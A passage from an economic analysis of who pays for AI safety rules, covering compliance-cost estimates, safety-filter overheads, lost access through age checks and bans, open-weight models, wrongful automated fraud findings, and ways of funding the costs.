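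The formula uses one pass-through rate, but audit fees probably reach prices more slowly than costs per answer. A company that already charges its most profitable price gains nothing by raising it when audit fees go up, because the audit costs the same at any price. The fee comes out of profit until some companies leave the market and the rest can charge more. A higher cost per answer makes each answer less profitable, so the company has an immediate reason to charge more or allow fewer answers. Full pass-through of the $20 million is therefore a long-run assumption. Car buyers seem to pay most of a cost that every carmaker faces, but an AI developer may be unable to pass on as much if it has to compete with free models that anyone can download and run without a filter.

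### The EU's estimates

The published totals for AI rules are forecasts of what companies will spend. None of those below measures changes in consumer prices or how those changes differ by household income. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), there were no reliable calculations even of companies' costs under the EU's AI Act, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

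When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost the provider of a high-risk system at most about €10,000. High-risk systems include software for hiring and credit decisions, and the Commission expected them to make up 5–15% of AI applications. Verification would add €3,000–7,500 for some of these systems. The Commission estimated that all providers together would pay at most €100–500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification.

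If companies passed on €600 million and the EU's 450 million people shared it equally, each would pay about €1.30 a year. In practice, the cost would be spread much less evenly. A firm that sells hiring software to 5,000 employers could recover €10,000 by charging each €2 more, while a firm with 50 customers would have to charge each €200 more.

The 2021 estimate assumed that companies could follow harmonised standards, which translate the law into technical specifications. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The Commission then surveyed companies that had volunteered to comply early, and estimated that costs would be 34% higher without standards, or €68–204 million a year.

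The 34% average is shaky. A fifth of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and the rest gave no figure. The average is 34% only if everyone who gave no figure expected no increase, and leaving them out raises it to about 57%. The survey had 44 respondents, but the percentages suggest that only 15 or 30 of them answered this question.

The Commission used these figures to support loosening the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the proposed changes could save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, and that the Commission did no separate impact assessment. More than half of the saving would come from dropping a duty to make sure staff understand AI. The 2021 estimate left this duty out because lawmakers added it later. The Commission assumed, without measuring it, that the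 duty cost €1,000 at each of 222,750 companies.

The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. It moved the deadline for many high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit, from August 2026 to December 2027, so much of the spending that the Commission forecast in 2021 is not yet compulsory. The savings estimate was based on the proposal, and the final law may save a different amount.

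### California's estimate and its critics

California drafted rules for businesses that use software to make significant decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a home. A business would have to tell people about the software and let them opt out. Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, Rinehart (2025) reviews the state's official cost assessment in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*

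The state's economists assumed that programmers at each business would need 240 to 360 hours to make the changes, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law would fall under the new rules, so they averaged three scenarios of 25%, 50% and 100%. Their estimate was $835 million in the first year and $125–250 million a year afterwards. Shared equally among 39 million Californians, that is about $21 each in the first year and $3–6 a year after that. California changed the rules before adopting them, so these estimates are for an earlier draft.

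Rinehart objects to the averaging and instead assumes that every business must comply, which would raise the first-year cost to about $1.4 billion. But a business that makes no automated decisions about people has little to change, so $1.4 billion is better treated as an upper limit than as a best guess. Rinehart's objection to the state's wage figures is stronger, because they are based on employees doing the work, and many small businesses would have to hire consultants. For a related rule on privacy risk assessments, Rinehart calculates that consultants would raise the cost per business from $6,768 to $17,760.

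Rinehart's ten-year totals are much higher than the underlying figures support. Rinehart uses the state's figures to estimate that the automated-decision rules will cost $18–28 billion. But one year at $835 million and nine years at $125–250 million add up to only $2–3 billion, even before discounting.

Rinehart also prompted three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours of work. The last two columns of this table are based on those estimates, not on any company's records.

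| Rule | Official first-year hours per business | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California, automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Proposed federal reporting rule for the largest AI models | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

The results only partly support Rinehart's inference that officials underestimate compliance costs. All three models predicted more work in later years than California's economists did. In the first year, though, ChatGPT's range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one, and Claude's figure for the federal rule is four times ChatGPT's. Official paperwork estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart cites a 2018 review in which Congress's auditors found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than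 12 million hours.

A later article, *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), used four language models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a broader California bill on automated decisions. Most estimates were between $2 million and $6 million per company over ten years. Yet the highest first-year cost from any of the models was $132,000. Ten years at that rate would cost $1.3 million, or about $2.2 million if the rate doubled when compulsory audits began in 2030. The models' ten-year totals are too unreliable for calculating what customers would pay.

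### What a safety filter adds

Developers can measure how much computing a safety filter uses, so they can estimate its cost more accurately. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives figures for two versions of the filters the company uses to block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. The first version raised computing costs by 23.7%, and the second adds about 1%.

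Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimated the 23.7% by applying a cost to each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, in a random sample of real queries to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. The first filter was expensive because separate models had to read the conversations too. Anthropic researchers gave the example of using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which adds about 25% to running costs. They found that reusing calculations the large model has already made could add far less. The newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, combines this method with a cheap first check on all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive check.

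For a $20 monthly subscription that uses $8 of computing, the first filter would add $1.90 a month and the second $0.08. A regulator relying on the first figure would have overestimated the cost of a similar filter a year later by a factor of more than 20.

Filters also refuse some harmless queries, a burden on users that isn't reflected in the price. The first version refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, or about two a year for someone who sends 500. The newer system refuses 0.05% of all real traffic.

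Anthropic measured its own systems, and a filter that covered more subjects could cost more. Anthropic had already installed its filters without a rule that specifically required them, so a mandate would add little to its costs but could add a lot to those of a competitor without a filter.

### Who pays when the product is free or sold at a loss

A free chatbot has no price to raise, and many paid AI services cost more to run than customers pay. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some expenses, rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By that measure, the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in.

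In the short run, the owners of a company like this can pay for a safety rule. The $20 million a year from the earlier example is $5 million a quarter, or 0.05% of OpenAI's loss. Per-use costs can be much larger. If OpenAI spent $5 billion a quarter on computing for its users (an invented figure), a filter that added 23.7% to that spending would cost nearly $1.2 billion, while one that added 1% would cost $50 million.

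Investors cover these losses because they expect to earn the money back. A safety cost they absorb in 2026 may reach customers years later as a higher price, or stay with the investors if the profits never come. Current prices don't reliably indicate which will happen. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes part of OpenAI's growth to aggressive price cuts. A new safety cost could have made those cuts smaller, in which case customers would have paid more than they otherwise would have, even without a price rise.

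A company can also recover a cost by giving users less. Suppose a free plan allows 100 messages a day and the company won't spend more on it. A filter that raises the cost of each message by 23.7% would cut the limit to about 81 messages, and one that adds 1% would cut it to 99. The company could instead make free users wait longer or give them a weaker model. Light users might not notice any of this. Heavy users who can afford a subscription can avoid it by subscribing, so the loss falls mostly on heavy users who can't afford one.

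Advertising is another source of money. OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, and Landymore reports that by August its ad business was on track to bring in $1 billion a year. That is about $250 million a quarter, or 2.5% of the company's third-quarter revenue. Adverts take up users' attention, and advertisers may recover some of the cost from their own customers. OpenAI had many reasons to want more revenue, and there is no evidence that safety rules were an important one.

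OpenAI's president says most of the company's revenue now comes from businesses. Many of the people who eventually pay for its safety spending may therefore never have used ChatGPT.

### From the model developer to the customer

Many AI products combine one company's model with another company's application. For example, a tutoring app might charge students $15 a month and pay a model developer $3 of that. If a safety rule raises the developer's price by 10%, the app's cost per student rises by $0.30 a month. Passing on only that amount would raise the student's price by 2%. If the app always charges five times what it pays for the model, the student's price rises by $1.50, five times the added cost.

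The rule may also apply to the app itself, and each company would prefer the other to do the work. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of this problem. A developer makes a general-purpose AI model with a level of safety D. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can raise the safety to a final level S. The two share revenue, which grows with S. In the simplest version:

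developer's profit = developer's share × S − D²

specialist's profit = specialist's share × S − (S − D)²

Because of the squared terms, each further improvement costs more than the last. This table shows the paper's example when the two companies split revenue equally.

| Safety rule | Developer's level (D) | Final safety (S) | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
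| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A weak rule on the specialist alone makes the product slightly less safe. The developer would normally invest in safety because a safer product earns more, but under the rule it can stop, because the specialist must reach a safety level of 0.49 anyway to sell anything. The specialist then does all the safety work and loses almost all its profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire this way under any revenue split that gives each company a share. A stricter rule of 0.7 on the specialist would improve safety but leave the specialist with no profit.

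Rules that bind both the developer and the specialist can make both companies better off. Without a rule, they could agree to make the same investments, but once the developer had done its part, the specialist would earn more by doing less than it promised. The rule stops either company from backing out. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation.

In the third row, total revenue doubles from 0.5 to 1, so customers pay for the improvement. The model doesn't include consumer prices, so the extra revenue could come from higher prices or more customers. It also has only one developer. If specialists could switch to a competitor with a safer AI model, a developer that stopped investing in safety would lose business, and a weak rule would be less likely to backfire.

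The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while many of the high-risk duties for application makers won't apply until December 2027. The current rules therefore differ from the case in which regulation backfires. When Laufer and colleagues simulated one developer and three specialists, a rule on the developer alone improved safety slightly in all three uses.

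### Whether small companies pay more

Small companies spread a fixed cost over fewer customers, and they are more likely to need outside help. They may give up on a product instead of charging $200 more for it. Research on privacy law gives this some support. Janßen and colleagues (2022) found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation drove about a third of apps off Google's app store and reduced the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, cites that result as one of the hidden costs of regulation. The result doesn't show that an AI safety rule would have an effect of the same size.

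Several laws exempt small developers by setting a threshold for the computing used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model is powerful enough to fall under its strictest duties if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10²⁶. When researchers proposed the 10²⁶ threshold in 2023, that much computing cost roughly $100 million, which only a rich company could afford.

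As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold for the computing used in training gradually applies to smaller companies. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, addressed this by adding a second condition, that training cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. The amount of computing used in training is also a less reliable guide to what a model can do now that many models improve their answers by computing for longer when someone asks a question. Some researchers therefore prefer a threshold based on a company's total AI spending.

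An exemption saves a small company's customers $200 each, but they lose whatever protection the rule would have given them. Thresholds for training don't help a small company that builds hiring software on somebody else's model, because the EU's high-risk duties depend on what the software does. The EU gives such companies simpler paperwork instead. The Commission estimated that extending this to medium-sized companies would save each about €2,000 of an €8,000 documentation and information cost.

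### Letting AI do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to make compliance much cheaper. AI agents could test models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write the reports a law requires and answer regulators' questions. Some developers already use AI to search for weaknesses in their models. If AI cut the $20 million fixed cost to $2 million, the small company's cost would fall from $200 per user to $20, and the large company's from $0.20 to $0.02. The small company's cost per user would still be 1,000 times the large company's, but many more of its customers could afford it.

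Two writers who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI propose a compromise called an automatability trigger, under which a legal duty takes effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying cheaply. In their example, developers would have to test whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The duty would begin a month after the government confirmed that an automated test existed, cost no more than $10,000 per model, and had false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1% each. For a company with 100,000 users and one new model a year, the test would cost at most $0.10 per user per year.

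This is a forecast, and the saving depends on what the rule requires. AI can't guard a data centre's doors, replace human testers if the law requires them, or shorten a compulsory six-month wait before a company releases a model's parameters. Paul Ohm, a law professor, has predicted that automation will bring most compliance costs close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of these costs to remain. Prices could also stay high if only one or two companies sell an approved testing tool, because they can keep much of the saving for themselves.

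The trigger also shifts risk onto the public, because a cheap test for a dangerous ability may arrive after the ability does. Until the test arrives, the company avoids the cost of compliance, and anyone the model harms bears the loss.

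## Who loses access to AI under safety rules, and who is protected

A safety rule can hurt people who use AI for free, as most users do, if it takes away the free product. About 3% of Bank of America's household customers paid for AI early in 2026, and the median paying household spent $20, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). CBS News reported that the share at PNC, another American bank, was 2%.

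### Who uses AI and who pays for it

The table compares Americans with low and high incomes on three measures. The chatbot figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. The household figures come from USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026), which uses a Census Bureau survey. Consumer Edge, which analyses card payments, counted people who pay for AI on their own cards.

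| Measure | Lowest income group | Highest income group |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots, February 2026 | 41% (below $51,900) | 66% (above $155,600) |
| Someone in the household used AI, June 2025 | 40.2% (below $25,000) | 76.7% ($150,000 or more) |
| Pays for AI, early 2026 | About 2.4% (below $40,000) | About 5% ($150,000 or more) |

The gap in paid AI use between the richest and poorest groups grew from 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in a year, which Consumer Edge describes as widening. But the share who pay roughly doubled in every group, and the richest group went from being about 2.3 times as likely to pay as the poorest to 2.1 times as likely.

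Money explains only part of the gap in use. Among people aged 65 or over, 23% use chatbots, and many people in this group have low incomes because they have retired. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason for not using chatbots, and about seven in ten said they were unlikely to start within a year. Gottfried and colleagues didn't list cost as a possible reason, so the survey can't show how many people are put off by cost.

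Whom a rule affects also depends on which product it covers. Epoch AI, a research group, looked at the household incomes of each chatbot's weekly users in a survey in March and April 2026. People with household incomes below $50,000 make up 24% of American adults. They were 17% of ChatGPT's users and 6% of Claude's, but 32% of the users of Meta AI, which is free and built into Facebook and WhatsApp. Poorer people would therefore make up a much larger share of those affected by a restriction on Meta AI than by the same restriction on Claude.

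Some people would lose a tool they need for their job. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 Americans who used AI for work, half relied on a free version or their own subscription, and a third used only a service their employer provided.

The gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is about as large as the one between rich and poor Americans. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the Global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, the shares had risen to 28.8% and 16.2%, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). In both periods, working-age people in the North were about 1.8 times as likely to use it as those in the South.

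Microsoft estimates these shares from activity on its own products, adjusted for each country. The shares are better for comparing countries than for judging how many people use AI. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts US use at 31.3% early in the year, well below Pew's 49%, partly because Pew asked whether people ever use a chatbot.

Most of the gap in access to AI has little to do with safety rules, which can take AI only from people who have it or are about to get it. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds weak skills and institutions to these barriers.

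### Free plans and age checks

Companies already limit free use for commercial reasons. Michigan Public (2026) reports that free ChatGPT users get ten messages every five hours with the default model before OpenAI moves them to a weaker one. A safety rule that made each answer more expensive could lead companies to tighten such limits. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of this, but one would be hard to recognise because companies change their limits often and rarely explain why.

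Age checks are a better-documented way for people to lose access. Since March 2026, Australian industry codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children, which usually means checking users' ages. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating ChatGPT users' ages from their behaviour. Users it judges to be minors get a more restricted version, and adults misjudged as minors can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers and pressure from legislators, though no single law required it to make the change.

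Identity checks can also apply to businesses. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required software developers to show a government ID from a supported country before they can use some of its advanced models. The company chose this policy itself to prevent misuse, but it also excludes honest developers in unsupported countries.

People without documents tend to be poor. More than 7 million adult US citizens had no valid government photo ID in 2023, according to researchers at the University of Maryland, and about 800 million people worldwide have no official proof of identity. Using software to estimate age from a selfie doesn't always solve the problem, since it requires a decent camera and is least useful for adults who look close to 18.

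Suppose a chatbot has 100 million adult users and its age check wrongly classifies 2% of them as children. If 5% of those 2 million can't prove their age, 100,000 adults lose access. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) found that American users of generative AI would want an average of $98 to give it up for a month. At that rate, the 100,000 adults would lose about $118 million in value a year, nearly six times the $20 million that testing and audits cost the large company in the earlier example.

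The true loss would be smaller if the chatbot still offered these people a restricted version, or if they could switch to a competitor that doesn't check ages. A law that applies to every company removes the second option, so it could harm excluded adults much more than the same age check at one company.

### Countries, vetted customers and old models

Italy is the clearest case of a country losing access because of a regulator. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, citing privacy and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries, and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block rose at the same time.

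Their later analysis of over 36,000 developers complicates this. Less experienced Italians produced more and better code in the days after the ban, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been wasting time on bad suggestions. The value of access therefore varies a lot between users. These were also professionals who knew how to use a VPN, and people with fewer technical skills probably found the block harder to avoid.

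Companies sometimes withhold a product from a country before anyone orders them to. In 2024 Meta declined to license its new image-reading models to people and companies based in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Apple delayed its AI features there, citing competition law. Neither dispute was mainly about AI safety, and both companies were lobbying against the rules they blamed. An earlier launch elsewhere is decent evidence that European law affected the timing, but not that the law left the company no choice.

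A developer may also reserve a capable model for selected customers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. Selected organisations could use the model to fix their own systems, while a small clinic or a local water company had to wait to receive fixes made by others.

The restriction delayed wider access to this capability by only five months. By September, an American developer had found that a freely downloadable Chinese model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level, according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. That time is still useful if defenders spend it fixing widely used software, because the fixes protect everyone who runs it, including people who could never have become vetted customers.

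Developers mostly retire old models for commercial reasons. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, and no safety rule required it either time. After the first removal, in August 2025, users protested and OpenAI brought the model back, at first only for paying customers. By the second, in February 2026, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

The law could add to these withdrawals. EU rules give developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. A company with an old, cheap model that earns little may retire it instead of paying to document it, as some carmakers dropped ageing designs. But AI companies retire models every few months anyway, so only models withdrawn earlier in Europe than elsewhere, or in unusually large numbers before the deadline, would count as losses caused by the rule.

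### Open-weight models as the used cars of AI

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It gives people with little money an alternative to paying for the newest product. Several companies can offer the same model, so competition keeps its price close to the cost of computing. Users can also run a small model on their own computers, without message limits or age checks, and the developer can't retire it.

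For poorer countries, the ability to adapt AI may matter as much as its price. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends low-cost "small AI" that suits local languages and works through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It also warns against depending on a single supplier. A local company can modify an open-weight model for a language that large developers neglect, and can move it to another host if prices rise.

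The best-documented users of Chinese models aren't poor. Two House committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Epoch AI found that 34% of DeepSeek's weekly users in the US had household incomes below $50,000, compared with 24% of adults, but its survey included only 43 DeepSeek users, so the difference could be due to chance.

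Chinese taxpayers and American AI companies may also be paying for part of the low price of AI around the world. The committees say that Chinese developers lose a lot of money and survive on state funds and subsidised computing, and that major developers copied abilities from American models by collecting the models' answers through fake accounts. That support could end, as some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

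### What the House committee chairs proposed

The November 2026 report came from Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of its 12 recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product.

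These proposals wouldn't stop an ordinary company from using a Chinese model for private customers. But a small contractor that serves both the government and private clients might stop using Chinese models completely, because running two systems is expensive. Suppose it spends $1,000 a month on a Chinese model for 1,000 customers and the permitted alternative costs five times as much. Switching would add $4 per customer per month, plus the cost of making the switch, which the committees say can take months of work.

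The chairs compare Chinese AI to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies. The American phone companies that bought this equipment were mostly small and rural, and they chose it because it was affordable and worked, despite a warning from Congress in 2012. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it, but at first provided only $1.9 billion, about two-fifths of the approved costs. Until Congress added the rest in December 2024, small companies had to cover the difference or leave the old equipment in place.

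Garbarino and Moolenaar also want the government to support an American open-weight alternative. The investigation examined whether American policy does enough to spare companies a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The two chairs have urged President Trump to back low-cost American models, The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes separate legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. If a good American alternative exists before the restrictions start, small companies will lose much less.

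### The security case, and where the car comparison fails

The security case for limits is serious. The committees report that someone with a few thousand dollars of computing can remove the safeguards from the Chinese model that builds cyberattack tools. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees also warn that a Chinese model may behave in harmful ways that ordinary tests miss.

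A ban on using Chinese models in government work could protect an agency from a model with hidden flaws, but it wouldn't stop criminals from downloading the same models. To reduce misuse, a government would have to prevent the release of the most dangerous models, and Congress can't do that for a Chinese developer. If it limited only American developers, honest users would lose access to cheap models while attackers kept the Chinese ones. The case for such a limit is stronger if an American model is clearly more dangerous than anything already available.

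Open-weight models differ from used cars because people can copy them at almost no cost. When new cars become more expensive, used ones do too. A strict rule for new AI products could lead many more people to use open-weight models without making those models scarcer, although the computers that run them could become more expensive.

Copying also makes a ban much harder to enforce. A government can permanently remove an old car from the road by destroying it, but deleting one copy of a model leaves all the others. The committees point out that people can rename a model and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

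A model also doesn't wear out. Used cars gradually leave the road, so a standard for new cars eventually reaches almost everyone, but an unsafe model from 2026 will work just as well in 2046. It will probably become less useful to honest users as better models appear, but it will become less dangerous only if people fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

### People a computer wrongly accused

AI safety rules often protect people other than those who use the AI. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. It compared claimants' statements with employers' records and sent questionnaires about any differences, often to online accounts that people no longer checked. If claimants didn't answer in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. They had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times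 the amount, and the state could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from the system's first two years.

| How the agency decided | Fraud findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings were wrong. The state refunded nearly $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement. MiDAS mostly applied fixed rules rather than using a trained model, so a law that covers only trained models would not have applied to it.

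In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused around 26,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud between about 2005 and 2019, and the government has since recognised many more victims. Officials often reclaimed the whole benefit over a small error, leaving families with debts of tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International (2021) reported that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and that the officials checking applications weren't told why the model had selected them. The Dutch newspaper Trouw found that the model also tended to select people on low incomes.

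The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It promised victims at least €30,000 each, or at least €780 million for the first 26,000. A better model would have prevented only part of the harm, because harsh repayment rules caused much of it, officials targeted some families without using the model, and courts upheld the officials' decisions for years.

Errors in benefit systems fall on people who need benefits, so these cases don't show that automated decisions are usually worse for the poor. An accurate system can pay an unemployed person faster than an overworked official can. But neither group chose the software or could switch to a competitor. Their position was much like that of a pedestrian in front of somebody else's car. Because only the agency picks the product, the market gives them little protection.

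### Protection that nobody can buy separately

Cyberattacks also harm people who never use AI. In 2017, before attackers had today's AI tools, the WannaCry attack disrupted English hospitals and led them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The patients had no influence over the hospitals' software. A rule that makes such attacks rarer protects patients who never use AI as much as those who pay for a chatbot.

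For the worst risks, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control, safety is what economists call a public good. A developer can't prevent a pandemic only for its subscribers, and protecting one person doesn't reduce the protection available to anyone else. People can therefore benefit without paying, so companies that depend on their customers' willingness to pay will tend to spend too little on safety.

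Poor people may gain more than average from some of this protection. In the first weeks of the pandemic in England, the age-adjusted Covid-19 death rate was 55 per 100,000 in the most deprived areas and 25 in the least deprived. If a pandemic that began with the misuse of AI followed the same pattern, preventing it would save more lives in poor areas, though this would not hold for a catastrophe that killed everyone.

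How the cost is shared strongly affects whether the protection is worth its price to a poor person. Suppose a rule lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million. Using the values of a statistical life from the earlier car example, this reduction is worth $10 to someone with an income of $50,000 and $3.80 to someone with $10,000. If each pays $5, the poorer person loses $1.20 by their own valuation. If the poorer person pays $1 and the other pays $9, both gain.

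Nobody can measure a risk reduction of 1 in a million, though, and estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by far more than the valuations do. These sums also leave out what people would pay to protect their children or humanity's future. Including those values would strengthen the case for the rule, but only if the rule reduces the risk.

### When a costly rule favours poorer people

For a poorer household, the balance is:

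net gain = direct harm avoided + shared protection − higher prices − value of lost access

A rule can be expensive in total and still benefit the people it protects if others pay most of the cost. Human review of fraud findings is an example. If a reviewer paid $30 an hour had spent 20 minutes on each of Michigan's 40,195 computer-only findings, the total cost would have been about $400,000. If that had reduced the share of wrong findings from 85% to 44%, it would have prevented nearly 16,500 wrong findings, at about $24 each.

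Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the real improvement could have been much smaller. Even at ten times the estimated cost, or $240, a review would cost little compared with a false debt of several thousand dollars. The state would have paid for the review, and unemployed people would have received most of the benefit. But a 44% error rate is still terrible. A rule that required the agency to measure and publish its errors would probably have helped more than one that only required a human signature.

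Rules for chatbots are harder to judge. If a developer recovers the cost from subscribers, more than 97% of the lowest-income cardholders in Consumer Edge's data pay nothing directly. The cost could still be regressive among subscribers, and businesses would pass some of their costs on. Even so, most poorer people would get any shared protection almost free, as long as they kept their access. Losing a free chatbot could easily leave them worse off than a price rise would have.

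To find out who loses access, researchers would need to track AI use by income before and after a rule takes effect, in places with and without it. Australia's codes offered one opportunity in March 2026, and the EU's high-risk rules should offer another in December 2027. Total use is too crude a measure because someone moved to a weaker model still counts as a user. Developers would have to disclose what free users receive and how many people fail or abandon an age check.

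To help show who benefits from safety rules, agencies that use automated decisions could publish how often they reverse them, broken down by income and by whether the person appealed. Counting only successful appeals would miss many errors, since people with little money or time are less likely to challenge a wrong decision. Agencies could avoid this by rechecking a random sample of all their decisions, whether or not anyone challenged them.

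## Ways to change who pays

The same safety rule can cost a poor household $5 a year or almost nothing, depending on how the cost is shared. If a US AI safety rule cost $1 billion a year, developers could recover the money through a flat charge on every household that uses AI. The government could instead collect it as a percentage of subscription revenue or pay from general taxation. Competition could also force developers to pay out of their profits.

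The table below divides the $1 billion among 135 million American households, using the average incomes and spending of the poorest and richest fifths in 2025. The assumptions are mine where no source is given, and they are rough:

- **Flat charge.** 80 million households use AI, including 40% of the poorest fifth and 77% of the richest, so each pays $12.50.
- **Subscription revenue.** Developers sell $40 billion of subscriptions a year, so the levy is 2.5%. About 2.4% of the poorest households and 5% of the richest have a $240 subscription. Businesses buy nearly all the rest, and recover the levy from households in proportion to what each one spends.
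- **General taxation.** The poorest fifth pay 1% of federal taxes and the richest fifth pay 70%.
- **Profits.** The poorest fifth own 1% of the developers and the richest fifth own 85%.

| Source of the money | Average cost, poorest fifth | Average cost, richest fifth | Per $100,000 of income, poorest | Per $100,000 of income, richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat charge per user | $5.00 | $9.63 | $28 | $3 |
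| Share of subscription revenue | $3.47 | $14.30 | $19 | $5 |
| General taxation | $0.37 | $25.93 | $2 | $9 |
| Developers' profits | $0.37 | $31.48 | $2 | $11 |

The flat charge and the levy are regressive, while paying the cost from taxation or profits is progressive. The poorest households pay $5.00 on average because four in ten pay $12.50 and the rest pay nothing. Some households would also stop using AI. If 30 million left, the other 50 million would have to pay $20 each. The loss is small for people who leave to save $12.50, since they can't have valued the product much, but it may be large for people who leave because they have no bank card.

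A levy on household subscriptions alone would hardly work. If 3.5% of households pay $240 a year, their subscriptions bring in about $1.1 billion a year, and the levy would take nearly 90% of that. Businesses would therefore have to pay most of any such levy.

Developers' profits are an unreliable source of funding because developers may raise their prices later. A profitable developer would also deduct the cost from its taxable income, so at the 21% federal corporate rate, taxpayers would bear $210 million of a $1 billion cost.

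### Shared tests, exemptions and delays

Publicly funding shared tests can reduce the total cost as well as shift it to taxpayers. If ten developers each spend $20 million building a test for the same danger, they spend $200 million on something a government could build once. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models at public expense and gives away its testing software, Inspect. Similarly, NHTSA has crash-tested new cars and published the results since the late 1970s.

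When a government pays for safety testing, users keep their access because developers have no new testing costs to pass on. But the testing then depends on the government's budget and priorities, which can change quickly. The US renamed its AI Safety Institute in 2025 and gave it a different mission. Public funding for tests also doesn't cover fixing the problems they find.

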